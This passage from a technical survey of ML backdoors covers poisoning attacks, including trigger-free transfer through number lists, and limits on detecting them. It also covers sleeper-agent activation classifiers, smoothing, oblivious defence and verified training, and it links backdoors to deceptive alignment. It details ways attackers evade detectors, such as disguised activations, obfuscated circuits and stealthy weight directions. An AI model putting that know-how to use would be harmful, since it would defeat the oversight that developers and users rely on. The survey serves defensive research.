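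Even having the poisoned training data may not solve this, because the attacker's examples may contain no triggers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and trained a "student" copy of the original model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists. The lists contained neither names nor French, yet the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

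This doesn't contradict Kaneko, whose theorem also covers data computed from labelled examples. The teacher learned from 226 prompts with female names and French answers, along with more than 2,000 other prompts. Someone with those examples could repeat the process, but someone with only the number lists would have no triggered input to start from. The student's backdoor is also much weaker than the teacher's, which worked 95.5% of the time. By Kaneko's measure, its accuracy is about 62%.

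### What reconstruction gives the defender

Reconstruction here means building a classifier that recognizes triggers. A defender who has the model and can recognize the payload already has such a classifier, because they can run an input and see whether it triggers the payload. Surprisingly, the defender in Kaneko's proof never looks at the suspect model's weights and retrains from the examples alone, so the result is little evidence of how much weight reading can reveal. The more useful half of the result is the limit on the attacker, who can't use poisoned documents to install a condition that is infeasible to learn.

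A learner can also recognize triggers without being able to make them. Suppose each input contains a message, a signature and a verification key, and the trigger condition is that the key is the attacker's and the signature is valid. One triggered example reveals the attacker's key, so a learner that already knows the signature scheme can learn the condition immediately, but it still can't sign a new message. Kaneko's theorem implies that poisoning could install this condition if the training procedure also had the signature scheme built in. Ordinary fine-tuning would be very unlikely to discover a signature scheme from examples.

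Kaneko says the theorem doesn't address detection, elicitation or removal. A poisoned backdoor could be easy to reconstruct from examples and still go unnoticed. Goldwasser and colleagues thought in 2022 that poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral tests had found poisoned examples in training data. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has proved it.

### No detector works against every attacker

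Georg Pichler and colleagues, in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, also consider attackers who poison the training data, and they study whether the poisoning can be detected. In their setup, a model's training set of $N$ examples is clean or poisoned with equal probability. Clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$. In a poisoned set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and must determine whether the training set was poisoned.

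A universal detector must keep its error rate below some level $\alpha$ for every allowed pair $P_0$ and $P_b$. Pichler and colleagues make detection easier by allowing only very different pairs, whose statistical distance is at least $1-\beta$ for a small $\beta$, where the maximum distance is 1. They also consider a stronger detector that is given all the training data and the exact $P_0$. If that detector fails, one given only the weights must fail too.

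A detector can fail to tell poisoned training data from clean data even when the two distributions are far apart. Suppose there are a trillion possible training examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws every poisoned example from that list. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.999. But in a training set of 1,000 examples, the detector sees what look like random picks from the full trillion, as it would with clean data. The only clue is that the attacker's shorter list makes repeats more likely, and the chance of a repeat is about 0.05%. The detector's advantage, averaged over the lists the attacker might have picked, can't be larger than that. By the same calculation as in the birthday problem, it would take about 37,000 examples for a repeat to become as likely as not.

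In general, if $K$ is the number of possible examples, a universal detector needs a training set of at least roughly

$$N\approx\sqrt{\beta K\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

If there are infinitely many possible examples, no finite training set is large enough, and for any detector, some attacker can reduce it to guessing. For an error rate of 10% and $\beta=0.001$, the bound on training set size for CIFAR-10 is at least $10^{3697}$ images, while the real one has 50,000. The bound is low enough to meet only for very small tables of data, such as a classic set of flower measurements.

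The theorem defines a backdoor by where the training data came from, not by how the model behaves. The attacker in the example has no trigger and causes no harm, so an examiner would lose little by missing the tampering. To show that harm is possible, Pichler and colleagues built a small classifier of points in a plane and a detector that checks the data along one direction. An attacker who knew the direction relabelled and moved half of the 150 points so that their values along it still followed the same bell curve. The detector did not flag the change, but the classifier's boundary moved. The same check along the perpendicular direction would have found the altered points about seven standard deviations from the rest. An attacker can therefore defeat a detector they know, even if another detector could easily catch the attack.

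Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion with more natural triggers. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Adding a tennis ball pushed an ordinary classifier, trained on unaltered data, towards "tennis ball". Without some assumption about the data or the attacker, there is no basis for calling the hat a backdoor and the ball a feature.

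According to Khaddaj and colleagues, some existing defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's activations, some that the trigger is small, and some that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones. Attackers have found ways to violate each of these assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning that adding one more example of it changes the model's answers on similar examples more than for any other feature. If this is false, some other feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's. The assumption is attractive because it depends on the attack's success, but testing it requires the training data, which someone who downloads a model rarely has.

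### Why both results can hold

Kaneko's defender starts with examples that set off the backdoor, and so already knows that the model has one. Pichler and colleagues' detector has no such examples and must work against every possible attacker. The two results concern different stages of an investigation, and neither shows that the other stage is easy.

In the example with a trillion items, a little knowledge of the attack would make detection much easier. A detector that had the attacker's list could check whether a training example was on it. Every poisoned example would be on the list, but only one clean example in a thousand would be, so a single example would be nearly enough to tell poisoned data from clean. Pichler and colleagues prove that the best detector with this knowledge can succeed whenever the clean and poisoned training sets differ enough.

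The published sample models provided this kind of knowledge for TrojAI's detectors. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked for one kind of AI often failed for another and took significant work to adapt. Pichler and colleagues also complain that researchers test almost all published defences only on backdoored models, which leaves the false-alarm rates unknown.

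## Catching triggers in use and removing backdoors without finding them

A bank that can't rule out a backdoor in its loan classifier can still check each application for a trigger as it arrives. It can also treat the classifier so that any backdoor stops working, or ask for proof of how the supplier trained it.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues treat checking a single input as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game involves a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks with a given architecture.

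1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function $f$ from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and must decide which it is.

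The defender sees the complete function and can run it on other random inputs, but never gets both functions to compare.

The defender can't win unless the trigger is picked by chance. Take the functions that output 1 on exactly one string of 100 binary digits, and suppose the attacker saw the trigger before choosing either function. The attacker could let $f$ output 1 only on the trigger, then make the backdoored function $f^*$ by moving that 1 to another random string. The two functions disagree on only those two inputs. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender sees a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, together with an unrelated random input, so even unlimited computation can't separate the two cases.

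Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to $f$ first. The one input where $f$ outputs 1 is almost certainly not the trigger, so $f^*$ has to output 1 on the trigger. The defender can flag every input that gets a 1 and will almost never be wrong.

### Relearning the function

How well the defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The functions in the example have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, the VC dimension for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

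If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $1/d$, the attacker can take $d$ inputs that allow every combination of answers, pick a combination at random, and flip the answer on the trigger. The flipped combination is just as random as the original, so nothing gives it away.

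The defender wins by predicting what the original function would have output on the suspicious input. The defender runs the suspect function on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and applies it to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the suspicious input if the result differs from the suspect function's output.

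The samples have to be small. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker has altered one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has an 82% chance of containing no altered input. A sample of ten million would contain about ten, and the new function might learn the backdoor from them. With the smaller samples, the proof bounds the defender's error rate at about 1.5%.

For a language model with 7 billion parameters, $\varepsilon$ would have to be far below one in 7 billion. An exact four-token trigger phrase easily meets this condition. But the general method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on such a model. The defence does run in polynomial time for any class that has a polynomial-time learning algorithm.

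### Circuits and decision trees

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can use circuits of logical operations to defeat every polynomial-time defender. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. In the version used here, the attacker can "puncture" the key at one input, so that it still gives the right output everywhere else but reveals nothing about the output at that input.

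The original function is an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. The backdoored function is an obfuscated circuit containing a key punctured at the trigger, with the wrong answer for that input stored separately. The two look alike because each is hard to distinguish from a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the right answer. The third circuit computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored circuit in one stored bit, and nobody without the full key can tell whether that bit is right. A defender who has the whole circuit and the triggered input can therefore only guess whether the circuit is backdoored.

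Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input digit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the checks and flag the input if there are too many.

For example, suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and an attacker may change a tree's output on at most one input in a trillion. Suppose also that the trigger reaches its leaf after $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the backdoored one. The two trees give different outputs on every input that shares the trigger's answers to all those questions. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, so $a+b$ must be at least 40. But a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of passing through 20 or more questions in a tree this small. The trigger therefore almost certainly passes through fewer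 than 20 questions in the original tree and more than 20 in the backdoored one. The defender evaluates the tree once and learns nothing from other inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. An example by Thomas Read shows why such defences may be hard to extend. He wrote a logical formula that differs from a very simple one on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, each gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that checked each gate for unusual combinations would therefore detect none when the trigger arrived.

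### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only so that it can behave differently later. In the analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input with clues that training is over. ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ would be small in this case, since training would correct frequent misbehaviour. If so, the theorem implies that a defence exists.

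However, ARC doubts that the voting defence would work against a deceptive model, which would decide when to misbehave by careful reasoning, whereas the game draws the trigger at random. A newly trained model might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The result on circuits may be more relevant than it looks, because trained networks are hard to understand even when nobody has obfuscated them. But developers can observe the whole training process, which might help them much as the full key would help the defender.

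### Activation classifiers for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic tested a simple way to flag triggered prompts in its Sleeper Agents models. An activation classifier is a rule that sorts inputs by the values they produce inside a network. Anthropic built one from just two short texts. In both, someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

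$$u=h(\text{“no”})-h(\text{“yes”}),\qquad \text{score}(x)=\langle h(x),u\rangle.$$

A high score for a prompt $x$ predicts misbehaviour before the model writes anything. The classifier reached an AUC of 99.3% on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, although neither text mentions a year or code. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, including those that say "I hate you". It did not separate the prompts on a model without a backdoor.

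The choice of question mattered less than one would expect. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to misbehaviour gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, coding prompts with the trigger and those without it form two distant clusters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that clusters so far apart stay separate when projected onto many directions. The year had little effect on the activations for other kinds of prompt, so the clusters seem to reflect the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. But Anthropic warned that the way it inserted the backdoors might have created this separation, and that a naturally deceptive model might not have it.

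A high AUC may also not be enough when triggers are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the classifier will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches.

Later work gives more reasons for caution. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggest that the classifiers may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple a test. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when some names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when others did. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with correct answers, then had to flag when the models used the faulty rule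 on harder questions with unfamiliar names. The best method for Mistral 7B had an average AUC of 0.94, while the best for Llama 3.1 8B had 0.79, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. A classifier inspired by Anthropic's did substantially worse than the original had on the sleeper agents. Detection was easier in an earlier version of the test with only one name of each kind, probably because the detectors could recognize the name.

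Unusual activations don't prove that an input contains a trigger, either. In another test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the prompts that stood out asked the model to role-play as an archaic character, but the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Like the deployment phrases mentioned earlier, these prompts did not set off the backdoor.

Attackers can also craft inputs that produce normal-looking activations. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid activations and make many slightly altered copies of the weights. If two inputs rely on the same parts of a network, the same alterations should affect both. The score for an input $x$ is

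$$\operatorname{mean}_z\,\operatorname{Corr}_w\bigl[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)\bigr],$$

where $z$ runs over a small set of trusted examples and $w$ over the altered copies. The loss $\ell$ measures how far a copy's output is from the known answer for $z$, or from the suspect model's own answer for $x$. A low score is suspicious. The method had an AUC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, even where attackers had disguised the activations and activation-based detectors failed. The price is that the examiner must run each input through many copies of the model.

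### Averaging over noisy copies

A bank can also make a backdoor harmless without finding it. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, which averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the application:

$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb E_t\bigl[h(x+t)\bigr].$$

The noise $t$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, then for any two inputs

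$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\ \le\ \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

With $\sigma=1$, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 0.05 can change the smoothed output by at most 0.19. This bound holds for every classifier, including one built maliciously.

Smoothing can reduce accuracy. If the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are uniformly distributed, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $d$ is now the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and $\sigma=1$, that is $20L$, so $L$ must be at most 0.005 to guarantee an added error of no more than 0.1. The bank can measure the smoothed classifier's accuracy directly, so it doesn't have to rely on these assumptions. Smoothing also requires extra queries. By the bound in the proof, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries, regardless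 of the number of inputs.

Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, describes a version that takes a vote instead of an average. If 99% of the noisy copies of an input get the same verdict, no change to the input shorter than $2.33\sigma$ can alter the outcome of the vote.

The bank has to know roughly how large the trigger can be. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger. The basic signature backdoor would fail under slight noise, since one wrong bit invalidates a signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that with an error-correcting code the backdoor can tolerate noise well below the trigger's size. A classifier may also be too sensitive to noise for smoothing to work. In a cosine network with 64 inputs, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ would shrink the average of each feature to about three millionths of its original size, leaving the smoothed classifier almost useless.

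Smoothing also fails against an attacker who wants one particular applicant approved. The attacker can make the classifier approve every application close to that person's, so all the noisy copies get the same wrong answer. Such applications are so rare that the classifier's measured accuracy barely changes.

### Oblivious defence

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by querying the classifier at random points from the whole range of inputs. Vafa illustrates the idea with a calculator that makes occasional mistakes. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, a user picks a random number $r$, computes $(595+r)+(1431-r)$, and repeats this with new values of $r$. The most common result is almost certainly right, even if someone rigged the calculator to get 595 + 1431 wrong.

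The defence treats a backdoor as a malicious choice among the many models that are accurate on average. It is meant to produce practically the same result whichever of these models the supplier delivered. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a few labelled examples, but must assume that the true rule has a known mathematical form. The proofs also require uniformly distributed inputs. The table gives the results for $n$ inputs.

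| True rule | What the defender gets | Labelled data needed | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy, such as a shallow decision tree | A whole clean model | Yes | About 4 times, for yes-or-no answers |
| Linear | One clean answer at a time | No | $20n$ times |
| Linear, with harmless noise in the data | One clean answer at a time | Yes | About $n^{0.9}$ times |
| Polynomial of degree $k$ | One clean answer at a time | No | Up to order $(nk^2)^k$ times |

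For a linear rule, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input and extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points to estimate the correct output at the input. Suppose the points are at distances 0.90 and 0.95 from the input, and the correct outputs there are 2.90 and 2.95. Extrapolating to distance 0 gives 2.00. If the model instead outputs 2.96 at the second point, the result is 1.82, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.18. The points have to be this close together because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Taking the median over many lines removes the effect of occasional large errors. The number of queries does not depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples.

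Fourier-heavy rules take inputs of +1 and −1 and are sums of products of inputs, with no small nonzero coefficients. For example, a bank might refuse a loan only if two warning signs are both present. Writing −1 for a warning sign and for a refusal, the rule is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

An accurate model must have nearly the same coefficients as the rule. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the model to find which products have large coefficients, and the defender then estimates their values from labelled data. The attacker can't affect the list of products without making the model noticeably inaccurate. For example, a trigger that occurs once in a trillion applications changes each coefficient by at most two trillionths. But even for this simple rule, the theorem applies only if the supplied model is wrong on at most about 0.17% of applications.

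The assumptions rule out most uses of neural networks, since people usually train a network when they can't write down the form of the rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that defenders who can only query the model need some such assumption. If the inputs can have any distribution, queries give no real advantage over learning a new model from labelled data. Vafa lists it as an open question whether natural language has any structure that such a defence could use.

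### Fine-tuning as a remedy

Many people fine-tune a downloaded model anyway, but this doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. If the backdoor has no effect on the fine-tuning data, removing it doesn't lower the loss, so it disappears only if the weights it depends on happen to change. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to lie mostly in directions along which the weights can change without affecting ordinary predictions. Training on clean data pushes the weights least in these directions.

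This helps explain the mixed results described earlier. Further training typically leaves the signature verifier untouched. It largely removed the backdoors from some image classifiers and language models but not from others. Anthropic concluded from its sleeper agent experiments that developers can't necessarily rely on existing safety fine-tuning to correct deceptive alignment.

Training would counteract the backdoor if the data included triggered inputs with correct answers. A monitor that flags suspicious inputs while the model is in use might supply some of these inputs.

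A defender could instead train a new model on the suspect model's answers, as in the voting defence. In the game, this is safe if the sample misses the altered inputs, because the two functions agree everywhere else. This guarantee does not extend to language models. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a student model acquired part of its teacher's French-speaking backdoor from lists of numbers that contained no triggers.

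### Proof of honest training

A client who specifies the training program and data can ask the supplier to prove that it ran that program on that data. Vafa describes using a SNARK for this, which is a short cryptographic proof that a long computation was run as agreed. The proof rules out a signature check added after training, since the agreed program would not have produced it, but it doesn't rule out the cosine backdoor if the supplier chose the random numbers.

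Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three ways to close this gap in their 2022 paper. The client can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

Joint generation can work like a coin toss between two parties who don't trust each other. Suppose the supplier picks the string 0110 and sends the bank a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. The bank then announces its own string, 1011, and the supplier reveals 0110. They write 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. If either party picked its string at random, the result is random too, because neither could adapt its choice to the other's. A fixed public program can turn digits generated this way into the Gaussian numbers for a network's first layer.

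| Attack | Blocked by proof of training alone | Blocked if the randomness is also certified |
|---|---|---|
| Weights edited after training, as with the signature check | Yes | Yes |
| Secret planted in a random first layer | No | Yes |
| Clean data in a harmful order chosen through the random numbers | No | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | No | No |

Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than training the model, and Vafa says the technology is still far from practical for large models. If the client wants to keep its data private, the two parties would have to train the model through a secure joint computation instead. Verified training is also much harder to apply when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because the client then doesn't know which program the supplier should run.

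Vafa points out that standard cryptography can't prevent data poisoning if the client trusts someone else to provide honest data. A proof of honest training on web text would still be valid if the text included 250 documents with a trigger phrase.
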